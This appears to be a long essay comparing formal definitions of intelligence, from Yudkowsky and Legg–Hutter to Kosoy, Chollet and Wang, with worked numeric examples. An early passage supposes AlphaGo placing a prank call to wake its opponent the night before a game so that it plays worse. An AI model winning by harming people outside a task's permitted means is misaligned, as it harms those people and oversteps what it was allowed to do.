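A later encyclopedia entry on general intelligence, written in the same tradition, gives learning a much larger role. It notes that people are far better than chimpanzees at learning domains for which they have no instincts, and it calls whatever makes this possible "general intelligence". It also describes general intelligence, slightly more theoretically, as "general cross-domain learning and consequentialism", where consequentialism means choosing actions for their expected results. A general intelligence can learn the workings of many domains and make plans that span several of them.

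The entry's example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo steered the board towards winning positions, but only by making legal moves. A prank call that woke Lee the night before a game might also have helped it win. To think of this, an AI would have to discover that a human was choosing the opposing moves, that people play worse when tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place phone calls. The plan would fail if the AI missed any of these facts.

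AlphaGo could not have made such a plan because nobody had programmed it with knowledge of phones or human psychology, and it could not acquire that knowledge itself. Either programming or learning would have been enough, because the plan depends on what the agent knows, not on how it came to know it. But if the system could not learn, its programmer would have to anticipate every useful way to win. The result of a real game depends on the players' sleep, the prize money, the car that brings the human to the match and many other things. A learning system can use causes that nobody thought to list.

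AlphaGo learned to play Go during training, so it is not an example of success without learning. Like the tiger, it learned within a narrow domain.

How much an agent has to learn also depends on how much the domains have in common. Someone who has learned to drive blue cars can drive red ones without further practice. The encyclopedia entry suggests that more distant skills may be related in the same way. Smithing and sword fighting, for example, both involve correcting a movement while making it, so a brain that is better at such corrections will be better at both. The more domains share such similarities, the more of them an agent can handle with the abilities it already has.

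Many people expected superhuman Go to require general intelligence, but it did not. On some tasks, a specialised program can even beat every general one. Suppose a programmer picks a long random string and computes its hash, a kind of fingerprint from which, if the method is secure, nobody can recover the original. A program that stores the string can immediately answer the question "Which string has this hash?" An agent without access to that program could study the problem for the lifetime of the universe and still fail, because it lacks a particular piece of information that no skill at learning can replace.

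### "Ask how much it learns"

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, they write, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea, but neither could survive the other's dive. People have flown faster and gone deeper than either, inside metal shells they designed themselves. Humans' distant ancestors never had to build a skyscraper or a moon rocket, so natural selection could not have put those skills into human genes, and people must have learned them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone assessing generality should ask how much something learns, not how much it knows.

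This argument about learning tasks one hasn't prepared for is a good one for people, but weaker as a claim about every possible agent. Engineers can put knowledge of skyscrapers into a machine directly, or train it on what earlier engineers wrote. In the second case the machine has learned, but it may not need to learn anything more when someone asks it to design a building.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider more than the quantity of learning. In their example, Alice and Beth move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth learns a map of the town. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive to places she has never visited, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps even design the streets of another town. Both have learned something lasting, but Beth's knowledge is useful for many tasks, and she can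 plan a new route without learning anything more.

AI methods also differ in how general they are. Deep Blue could not even play draughts. Yudkowsky and Soares note that variants of the algorithm behind AlphaGo broke previous records at chess and did very well at Atari video games. That method was more general than Deep Blue, but it still could not do everyday tasks such as buying milk from a shop.

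They admit there is no mature formal theory of generality. Informally, they call one intelligence more general than another if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments. They mention Legg and Hutter's formal definition in a note, but say they cannot quantify environments and challenges well enough to make their own description precise. As in 2008, the description concerns what an agent can do. They bring in learning when they explain how people became so general and how to recognise generality in something else.

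Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they prefer to define intelligence by what it does in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another part of the supplement. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but all are engines because they turn other forms of energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts short-term share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, although neither works like a human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore do not define intelligence as having "some learning module" or any other particular part. By their definition, anything is intelligent to the extent that it predicts and steers, and the market and Stockfish do this in narrow domains.

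Yudkowsky therefore uses learning to explain how people optimise in so many domains, but he has not made it part of his definition of intelligence, in 2008 or since. The encyclopedia entry does include the ability to learn new domains in its definition of "general intelligence". An agent that started with every skill it would ever need could satisfy the 2008 definition but not the entry's.

Even in 2008, though, Yudkowsky expected an intelligent agent to do impressive things with reasonable resources when people confront it with something it has not seen before, or "change the rules of the game (domain) a little". Whether this requires learning depends on what the agent is told. A good chess player who is told that pawns may now move backwards can work out new tactics from the rule, but if nobody tells her, she first has to discover the change from the games.

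## How performance across environments compares with optimisation across domains

Legg and Hutter's definition and Yudkowsky's have a lot in common. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky picked out Legg and Hutter's definition, from 71 that Legg had collected, as one of the few that resembled his own. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence* merges the two, describing universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals efficiently in many domains. Legg and Hutter would object to the word "efficiently", and other differences can also change which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

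| | Universal intelligence | Efficient cross-domain optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards set by the environment | The agent's own preferences |
| Success in one setting | Expected total reward, from 0 to 1 | Bits, with no upper limit |
| Setting | A computable environment | A domain, loosely defined |
| Breadth | Weighted sum over all computable environments | Many domains, with no weights |
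| Computing cost | Ignored | Counts against the agent |

### From rewards to preferences and back

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the same agent has to guess the results of coin tosses in one environment and climb a slide in another, and it discovers each goal from the rewards. In Yudkowsky's account, the agent already has preferences, which an observer has to infer.

Ranking the possible histories by total reward turns rewards into preferences. Going from preferences to rewards takes an extra decision, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. For example, someone who knows only that a chess player prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss still has to decide how much reward to give a draw.

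Yudkowsky considered using the average utility of the outcomes an agent achieves, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. This would have been closer to Legg and Hutter's sum, but he rejected it because utilities have no fixed scale. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them by 5, changes the average but not the agent's choices or its ranking of outcomes, so the averages of two agents with different preferences are not comparable. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem because all agents in an environment pursue the same rewards, on a scale that never goes above 1.

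*Measuring Optimization Power* also contains a version closer to expected reward. If an observer knows the agent's utilities and the likely results of each plan, they can work out what share of possible plans have at least as much expected utility as the agent's plan. An agent then gets no credit for a bad plan that happened to work. But a clever agent may predict the results better than the observer, who will then underrate it. Yudkowsky suggests in *Optimization* that the main sign of this would be that the agent keeps doing better than the observer expected.

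Domains and environments differ in what they include. The domain of chess covers the board and the legal moves. Yudkowsky wants a definition that credits creative shortcuts, such as snatching the opponent's queen off the board in a real-life conflict where no rule forbids it. Legg and Hutter's set of environments includes both one that allows only legal moves and a more complicated one that also contains the table, the room and an opponent who gets tired. In their terms, an agent that crosses from one domain into another, as Yudkowsky describes it, is using more of a single environment.

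### Muehlhauser's combination

In *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, combined the two definitions. He called Legg and Hutter's definition the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, because it measures an agent's power to shape the world according to its preferences. He then suggested dividing this power by the resources used, and equated the result with Yudkowsky's efficient cross-domain optimisation.

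Legg and Hutter's definition adds up rewards, while Yudkowsky's counts bits and divides by the resources used. Muehlhauser's account treats the division as the only difference, and his name for the first definition, "optimization power", makes the other easy to miss.

Muehlhauser admitted that his definition was vague, but thought a rough one was good enough to start with, since engineers had made great progress on self-driving cars without defining them precisely. In a note, he suggested that a more precise version could use a standard distribution of preferences and another of environments, with a penalty for using resources. The distributions could be weighted by what people care about, so that success at science would count for more than success at abstract painting, and success in the solar system for more than success inside a black hole.

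Goertzel (2010) had already proposed such a measure in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*. It weights goals and environments by chosen probabilities and adjusts the result for the computing power used. He wanted it to suit people and practical AI systems, which are general in some ways and specialised in others. Both proposals fill the gap in Yudkowsky's definition with a weighted average like Legg and Hutter's, but they let the weights depend on particular interests instead of simplicity alone.

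### A specialist and a generalist

Measuring performance in bits rather than rewards can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are three equally weighted environments, each with eight possible outcomes that are equally likely by default. A specialist achieves the best outcome in one environment and the worst in the other two, while a generalist achieves the second best in all three. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the second best 2 and the worst 0. The reward is 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst.

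| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Mean optimisation power | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Mean reward if second best pays 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Mean reward if second best pays 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The generalist always has more bits, but it has the higher mean reward only if the reward for the second-best outcome is more than a third. Which measure is more sensible depends on the task. Someone who gets all but one digit of a safe's combination right gains nothing, so a low reward seems appropriate, but the runner-up in a marathon has run almost as well as the winner.

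*Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a weakness of counting bits. Intuitively, the second-best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. One attempted fix measures each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome, but the score then changes if someone adds a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening.

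The specialist can also score higher in bits while the generalist has the higher mean reward, because bits have no upper limit. Suppose the first environment has about a million possible outcomes instead of eight. The specialist achieves the best one, worth 20 bits, and still fails in the other two environments. The generalist only just reaches the top quarter in each environment, worth 2 bits. The specialist now averages 6.7 bits and the generalist 2. If every outcome in the top quarter gives a reward of at least 0.9, the generalist still has a much higher mean reward. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI finds a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only a tiny bit better, and concludes that such an AI is nothing to fear.

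### Small targets that are easy to hit

In a discussion below *Optimization*, Legg criticised the counting of bits. He pointed out that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope or the slope is misleading. A very simple program on modest hardware could therefore get an enormous score, though nobody would call it a powerful mind.

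A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* made a similar objection by comparing two tasks for a program: outputting ten million identical binary digits, and outputting ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song. Only two sequences satisfy the first task, all ones and all zeros, so it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. The second takes fewer bits because far more sequences make pleasant songs. Yet a few lines of code can produce the identical digits, while composing a song seems to take real intelligence.

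Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people immediately think of the short program. An agent that could only submit whole sequences at random and find out whether each one passed would have more trouble with the identical digits than with the song. He distinguished the effort a problem seems to take, the optimisation power that goes into solving it and the intelligence of whoever solves it. For example, Deep Blue's programmers put in the effort to build it once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still had to optimise in every game.

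This is a reasonable defence of bits as a measure of outcomes. But it means that a clever achievement and an easy one can measure the same number of bits, so Yudkowsky has to use efficiency to distinguish them.

### Should intelligence depend on its cost?

Legg and Hutter consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If such limits are unavoidable, every agent is subject to them and the definition need not mention them. If they are avoidable, someone might discover a vastly more powerful way of computing, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. Few people would say its smaller brain made it more intelligent than a human.

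They still think efficiency is important, and write that one of the main goals of AI research is to get the most intelligence from each unit of computing power. But they regard efficiency as a separate quantity from intelligence.

Muehlhauser's intuition, by contrast, is that if two agents can shape the world equally well, the one that needs far fewer resources is "optimizing more intelligently". Yudkowsky mainly wants to avoid rating natural selection as highly as people. He argues that human engineers would make vastly better products than biology given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. Pei Wang, whose own definition includes limited resources, replies in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that a theory without them ignores a defining feature of intelligence.

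Legg and Hutter's claim that resource limits are superfluous is right for tests with a time limit. A chess program that takes too long to choose its moves loses on time, so its inefficiency lowers its score. In their formal framework, however, the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so an agent can waste any amount of computing power without losing reward. To make universal intelligence reflect this waste, one has to add a penalty for it.

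The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by resources, but a weaker one against Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution. He imagines giving human engineers and natural selection the same resources and asks which would achieve more. Someone who considers the rat no more intelligent than a person can still agree that the engineers would achieve more.

Dividing by resources also gives strange results. Suppose one agent achieves 2 bits using 10 units of resources, while another achieves 1 bit using 2 units. The first scores 0.2 bits per unit and the second 0.5, so the second counts as more intelligent although the first achieved more. An agent that achieves almost nothing could score higher than both if it used few enough resources.

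The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that the division made little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that it was "very naive". He gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed. Comparing both with a random guesser that makes one try per calculation suggests how much better. The guesser needs about a trillion tries on average to achieve 40 bits, so the first mind hardly improves on it. To achieve 80 bits, the guesser would need about a trillion trillion tries, roughly 600 billion times the number of calculations the second mind uses.

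Hanson suggested using a production function instead, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. This would show how much an agent gains from a little more memory or time. Yudkowsky objected that the inputs and outputs of thinking are hard to value. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and a thousand memories that go into an essay are not interchangeable like tonnes of steel. Market prices don't solve the problem, because someone has to set them and may do so badly.

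Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This leaves some pairs unranked. The agent that achieved 2 bits and the one that achieved 1 bit used different amounts of resources, so their results don't show which is more intelligent. Even a test with equal resources might not rank them, because one agent could do better with 2 units and the other with 10.

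### Economy of computation and economy of data

The resources Yudkowsky lists in *Optimization* include time, processing power, memory and the use of senses and limbs. This list combines two kinds of efficiency. An agent can use less computation or need less experience, and only the second has to do with how well it learns.

Suppose two people play the Two Coins Game with coins that each land heads 90 per cent of the time. Both start by guessing one head, which earns an average of 18 cents a round. Once they recognise the bias, they switch to guessing two, which earns an average of 81 cents. The first player does a long calculation after every toss and switches after 5 rounds. The second keeps a rough count and switches after 20. Over 100 rounds, the first can expect to earn $77.85 and the second $68.40.

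Universal intelligence would rank the first player higher, since that player learns from less data. But if the first player did a thousand times as much calculation as the second, dividing each player's winnings by the amount of calculation would give the second a much higher score. A penalty for computation can therefore make a player who needs less data look less intelligent than one who needs more.

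Data efficiency is not a pure measure of learning either. If a friend told a third player about the bias, that player would guess two from the first round and earn $81 without any data.

### Choosing the default

Counting bits of optimisation requires deciding how likely each outcome would be by default. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* showed how much the count depends on this choice by imagining two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco.

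If every possible state of the world is equally likely by default, pressing the first button shows an enormous amount of optimisation power. If the default is to press one of the two buttons at random, it shows 1 bit. If the default is to do nothing, and the perfect world would then never come about, the number of bits is infinite because that world's default probability is zero.

A default that reflects the agent's surroundings seems more sensible, since it is easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert. But working out how unlikely a taco is in the desert requires knowing how hard it is to get one there, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal. The reader therefore thinks finding the right default is "the entire problem".

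Another reader worried that the measure depends on what the observer knows. Someone who wrote an optimising program knows where it will end up and isn't surprised when it gets there. The reply was that the measure concerns how surprising the result would be without an optimiser, so knowledge of the program is irrelevant. This answers the worry well, but it doesn't settle what would happen without an optimiser.

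Legg and Hutter don't need a default for each environment, because the rewards already measure how well an agent has done, but their choice of weights on the environments is arbitrary. Yudkowsky would need a default for each domain, and also weights on the domains if he wanted a single score.

### Intelligence or wealth?

Hanson also asked, in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, how optimisation power differs from wealth. Breadth doesn't distinguish the two, since money is useful in almost every domain. A rich person can hire a lawyer, a builder and a doctor without knowing anything about law, building or medicine.

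Yudkowsky uses efficiency to distinguish intelligence from power. When a reader of *Optimization* objected that a man would become less intelligent if he lost his limbs, Yudkowsky answered that he would become less powerful. His intelligence is how well he uses the resources he has. Another reader imagined two identical computers buried on the moon, running the same program, but only one has enough energy to get out. That computer can do much more to the world, but by Yudkowsky's distinction they are equally intelligent.

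It is less clear whether knowledge counts as a resource. The same reader expected to be able to build some sort of motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but at best a wooden bicycle on a desert island. The junkyard is clearly a resource, and the internet probably is too, but the relevant web pages might not be if the reader had memorised them beforehand. If knowledge in someone's head is a resource like money, having more of it doesn't make them more intelligent, but if it is part of the person, an expert who learned everything years ago can count as highly intelligent without learning anything more.

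In Legg and Hutter's framework, money, energy and junkyards belong to the environment, which starts in the same state for every agent. Two computers running the same program have the same policy, and so the same universal intelligence. But anything the agent knows at the start is part of its policy, and raises its score whenever it brings in more reward.

### Kosoy's measure

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that combines elements of both definitions. It resembles a remark by Legg and Hutter, who call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. They did not use difficulty in their weights, but Kosoy bases her score on something very similar. In simplified form, an agent's goal-directed intelligence is

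$$g = C_{\text{policy}} - C_{\text{goal}} - C_{\text{beliefs}}$$

$C_{\text{policy}}$ is the complexity of the simplest policy that achieves the goal at least as well as the agent's own. Subtracting the complexity of the goal and of the agent's initial beliefs about its environment gives $g$. If the three complexities are 1,000, 100 and 200, then $g$ is 700. An observer doesn't need to know the agent's real goal, because the measure uses whichever goal and beliefs give the highest $g$.

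The subtraction prevents an agent from getting a high score through a goal made to fit its behaviour. Any behaviour, however senseless, is perfect for the goal of behaving in exactly that way, but such a goal is about as complex as the behaviour itself, so $g$ is close to zero. An agent gets a high score only if a fairly simple goal and simple beliefs explain behaviour that is hard to produce. Winning at chess is an example, since the rules are short but playing well is difficult.

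Kosoy's complexity includes the length of a program and the time and memory it takes to run the policy and to prepare it beforehand, where preparation corresponds to training. Length alone would usually leave little difference between the policy and the other two terms, because "the best policy for this goal, given these beliefs" is a short description of even a brilliant policy. She uses the logarithm of the times, so searching through every string of $n$ bits adds about as much complexity as storing $n$ bits. She later realised that length alone is enough if the beliefs are like AIXI's initial ones, because no program can compute those.

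For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, $g$ is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power, with policies as the outcomes. Each extra unit of complexity halves a policy's default probability. If the simplest policy that does well enough has a complexity of 1,000, the chance of drawing one as good at random is roughly $2^{-1000}$, or 1,000 bits. This weighting provides a general default and also answers Legg's objection about easy targets. Writing out ten million identical digits no longer earns a huge score, because a very short and fast program does it perfectly.

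Like universal intelligence, Kosoy's measure scores a policy by its expected performance under uncertainty about the environment. But Legg and Hutter test every agent on the same enormous set of goals, while Kosoy looks for a single goal that fits the agent. Changing the programming language used to measure complexity shifts $g$ by at most a fixed amount, but it can drastically change how universal intelligence ranks agents.

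Kosoy's measure uses computing power to help determine how difficult an achievement is, but using more than necessary does not lower an agent's score. Two chess programs that always make the same moves get the same $g$, even if one does a thousand times as many calculations to find them. Legg and Hutter's rat would therefore get the same score as a person who behaved in the same way.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of Kosoy's research programme, includes a related measure. A commenter on the overview suspects that this measure could give low scores to some programs that pursue goals very effectively, because a program that explicitly searches for the best action can be quite short, and so have low complexity.

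Kosoy's measure doesn't depend on where a policy came from either. If one chess program learned its moves from millions of games and an engineer wrote another that plays identically, both have the same goal-directed intelligence.

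## Intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills

Under Legg and Hutter's definition and Yudkowsky's, a program that learned to play chess is no more intelligent than one programmed to make the same moves. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) instead defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how much skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience.

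### Two ways to buy skill

Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which she could have applied to many other things. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in people, but Chollet argues that it is not evidence of intelligence in a machine that became good at chess in a different way.

*A General Theory of Intelligence* makes a similar point about IQ, which psychologists originally calculated by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 could solve the problems that a typical twelve-year-old could. Since babies start with very similar abilities, such a child had probably learned faster than other children. But two computer systems can start with completely different abilities, so you can't tell from their present skills which of them learns better.

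Chollet says a machine's makers can "buy" skill for it by building in knowledge. For example, in the 1960s the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, using a method its programmer had worked out. Chollet credits the programmer with the intelligence, and considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

The makers can also give a program skill by supplying training data. For example, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good action. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored situation and repeats the action paired with it. The program learns, but it never gets better at handling situations unlike those it has stored. With enough examples, it could still master any game for which its makers can generate unlimited data.

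Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

Adding more tasks to a test doesn't help if the developers know the tasks beforehand, because they can prepare the system for each one. Chollet therefore wants tests to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. This is close to requiring the system to learn tasks it wasn't prepared for, but he notes that even a fixed program can cope with some novelty. For example, an engineer's rules for recognising cats in one set of photographs may also work on photographs the engineer never saw.

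The argument shows that skill at a known task is poor evidence of how well a machine learns. This makes it poor evidence of intelligence only if intelligence is the ability to learn, which people who define intelligence by performance, such as Legg and Hutter, don't accept.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet distinguishes a learner from the "skill program" it produces. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training method is the learner and the finished network is the skill program. The skill program can have a working memory and adjust to new situations within its task, as the coin player's rule did, but Chollet attributes intelligence only to the learner.

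With slightly simplified notation, a learner's intelligence is

$$I = \text{average over tasks of}\left[\omega\,\theta \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{G}{P+E}\right]$$

The average covers the tasks in a chosen scope. $\theta$ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and $\omega$ is the value the evaluator places on solving it. $C$ is a possible course of training that brings the learner to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. A learner that often fails scores lower, because the sum leaves out the courses of training in which it does not reach that level.

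The fraction contains generalisation difficulty ($G$), priors ($P$) and experience ($E$). Chollet measures all three with Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter use to measure environments. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task, and $K(S)$ its length in bits. $K(S \mid X)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $S$ when given $X$.

Priors are the share of the solution that the learner's initial state already supplies:

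$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid \text{start})}{K(S)}$$

Only knowledge relevant to the task counts as priors. Adding a cookery book to a chess program hardly increases its priors for chess.

Experience is the relevant information that the learner receives and doesn't yet have, added up over all the steps of training:

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)}\sum_t \big[K(S \mid \text{learner}_t) - K(S \mid \text{learner}_t, \text{data}_t)\big]$$

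If a learner fails to absorb a piece of information, it counts again the next time it appears. A slow learner's total experience can therefore exceed the information in the whole solution. Repetitions don't count against a fast learner, since they contain nothing new for it.

Generalisation difficulty measures how much the solution differs from what would have been enough during training. Let $T$ be the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Then

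$$G = \frac{K(S \mid T, \text{start})}{K(S)}$$

Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. During training, a learner sees that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the one at 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, at −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the new point correctly. In Chollet's view, preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that would have been useless in the past.

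### Equal skill, unequal experience

Suppose the shortest program that solves a type of puzzle is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with knowledge that supplies 200 of those bits, and a set of practice puzzles contains the other 800. The fast learner absorbs all 800 bits on its first pass through the puzzles. The slow learner has to repeat them, and the information it was still missing at each pass adds up to 3,800 bits. Both then solve new puzzles equally well. The simplest program that handles the practice puzzles, combined with the learners' initial knowledge, would still lack 500 bits of the solution, so $G$ is 0.5 for both.

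The table compares them with two systems that started with more knowledge but end up with the same skill.

| | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | $G/(P+E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Learner with a head start | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |
| Finished expert | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast learner scores four times as much as the slow one. The learner with a head start wastes no information either, but it had only 100 bits left to find, so its generalisation difficulty can't exceed 0.1. The finished expert had the complete solution from the start, so it scores zero. Under Chollet's definition, intelligence "must involve learning and adaptation".

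The formula also gives no credit for a task if the simplest program for the training examples also solves the test, because $G$ is then zero. One such task is answering 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8, an inference that Legg and Hutter want a test to reward. Chollet wants to exclude mere curve-fitting, but giving no credit seems harsh, since finding the simplest rule can be hard.

Chollet's measure of efficiency covers only information, whereas Yudkowsky's also covers computation. Chollet suggests that others could add penalties for computing power, time, energy or the risks a learner takes while gathering experience.

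Like universal intelligence, the measure cannot be calculated exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems that can learn the same tasks and start with similar knowledge, and fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach. The most intelligent system is the one that needs the least experience to reach that level. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC for such comparisons between people and machines.

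### Chollet against a universal scale

Chollet thinks Legg and Hutter's definition combines skill ("achieve goals") with adaptation ("a wide range of environments"). Like them, he thinks the definition implicitly includes learning, because an agent may not know its tasks in advance. He explicitly disagrees with them about measuring all intelligence on "a single absolute scale".

Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A person who runs well will often swim and throw well too, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. But even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Chollet considers human intelligence similarly specialised, and argues that anyone measuring intelligence has to state which tasks the measure covers. For now he would use tasks that matter to people, since researchers can meaningfully assess only those.

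This disagreement about scope is separate from the question of learning, because someone could measure how efficiently systems learn across all computable tasks, or how well they already perform on human ones. How the two formulas treat knowledge matters more for learning. Useful knowledge at the start raises an agent's score in Legg and Hutter's formula and lowers it in Chollet's, which gives little credit to an adult who already knows how to do a task and a lot to a child who picks it up quickly.

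Chollet wants a definition that directs research towards flexible machines, and he doesn't present his as the "one true" definition. A definition can direct research without matching everything people mean by "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it.

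### Wang's definition

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient if the system lacks a perfect procedure for a problem, and resources are insufficient if carrying out the procedure would take more than the system has.

Wang derives three requirements from this. The system must be finite, so it has to manage its limited speed and memory. It must work in real time, because new tasks can arrive at any moment and answers lose value if they come late. It must also be open, which means it can't refuse tasks it lacks the skill for or ignore information that contradicts its beliefs. An emergency doctor works under all three conditions. Patients arrive at any time, some have symptoms she has never seen, and she can't run every test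 on everyone.

Wang would not call a system intelligent if it already had every answer and the means to use it, however many problems it solved, because it would never need to adapt. For him, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which he calls instinct in animals and computation in machines. He accepts that instinct is usually simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a stable environment, and that neither works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence has the advantage where the environment changes, but not too fast or too radically.

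This view leads Wang to defend the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding a problem as one for AI once a computer has solved it. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he calls this fair, though many researchers complain that it denies them recognition. He argues that solving a problem takes intelligence when no one has a method for it, but a computer that has the method only needs to carry it out.

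Learning alone doesn't satisfy Wang's definition either. AIXI learns from every observation, but it uses unlimited computing power to evaluate every possible future. Wang notes that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by going through all the possibilities. He thinks AIXI addresses a fundamentally different problem from his own, though he doesn't call Legg and Hutter's definition wrong.

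*A General Theory of Intelligence* illustrates the difference between ability and intelligence with a hypothetical graph of a system's problem-solving ability over time. The slope of the line indicates the system's intelligence, and a fixed system has a flat line. Suppose one machine solves 90 of 100 problems in both January and June, while another improves from 10 to 40. The second machine is more intelligent by this standard, although it still solves fewer than half as many problems as the first.

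The slope is a poor measure of a very successful learner, which has less room to improve as its score approaches 100. Wang could answer that in an open world new problems keep coming. But the slope also conflicts with his view that adaptation is "the attempt, not the consequence". Suppose a shopkeeper orders extra umbrellas after three wet weeks, and a drought follows. She loses money, so her slope is negative, yet she adapted sensibly to what she had seen. Wang's other proposal, in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, handles this case better. It recommends checking whether a system would achieve its goals if the future were consistent with its past experience.

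Wang restricts intelligence to changes that an individual makes during its lifetime in response to its own experience. This excludes evolution, whose mutations don't depend on what earlier organisms experienced. Yudkowsky had to appeal to efficiency to exclude evolution.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that adaptability should replace generality as the goal of AI research. They sort definitions by whether they are based on doing tasks or on learning to do them, and by which tasks count: any tasks at all, any important tasks, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Combining the two criteria gives eight kinds of definition.

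Under their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system qualifies if it can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans lack the ability. It need not start out good at every one of these tasks.

Proponents of learning-based definitions give two main reasons for preferring them. First, resources are finite. A system that divides its energy among an unlimited number of tasks has almost none for each, whereas one that learns what it needs can concentrate on a few. Second, checking whether a system can already do everything requires an ever-growing collection of tests, but learning has a natural measure, which is how quickly the system adapts to new tasks.

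Learning speed can reflect prior knowledge as well as the ability to learn. Suppose one bookkeeper masters a new accounting program in a day and another takes a week, but the first had used the previous version for ten years. Her speed mostly reflects what she already knew. Training can give a machine the same sort of advantage, so a fair comparison also needs Chollet's controls for prior knowledge. Measuring speed still requires choosing test tasks, since a system may adapt quickly to some and slowly to others.

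Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless criticise Chollet's use of the word "general", because he speaks of general intelligence while admitting that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. They agree with him that intelligence lies in gaining skills rather than having them.

### The fast learner and the finished expert

Defining intelligence as the efficiency of learning seems to give the wrong result in two cases. Someone who learns quickly but never becomes good at anything might count as highly intelligent, and an expert who has stopped learning would not.

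Chollet's formula excludes the fast learner who stops improving too early, because it requires a certain level of skill. Suppose solving a task means getting 80 per cent of the answers right. A student who takes a week to reach 80 per cent gets credit, but one who reaches 60 per cent in an hour and never improves does not. Chollet also gives a version with no fixed pass mark, which weights each task by the highest skill the learner can reach. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence sets a higher standard, since the system must eventually do better than people. The objection applies more to Wang's definition, because a system can adapt sensibly and still fail. But in *A General Theory of Intelligence* he worded it as a system's ability "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources", which requires some success.

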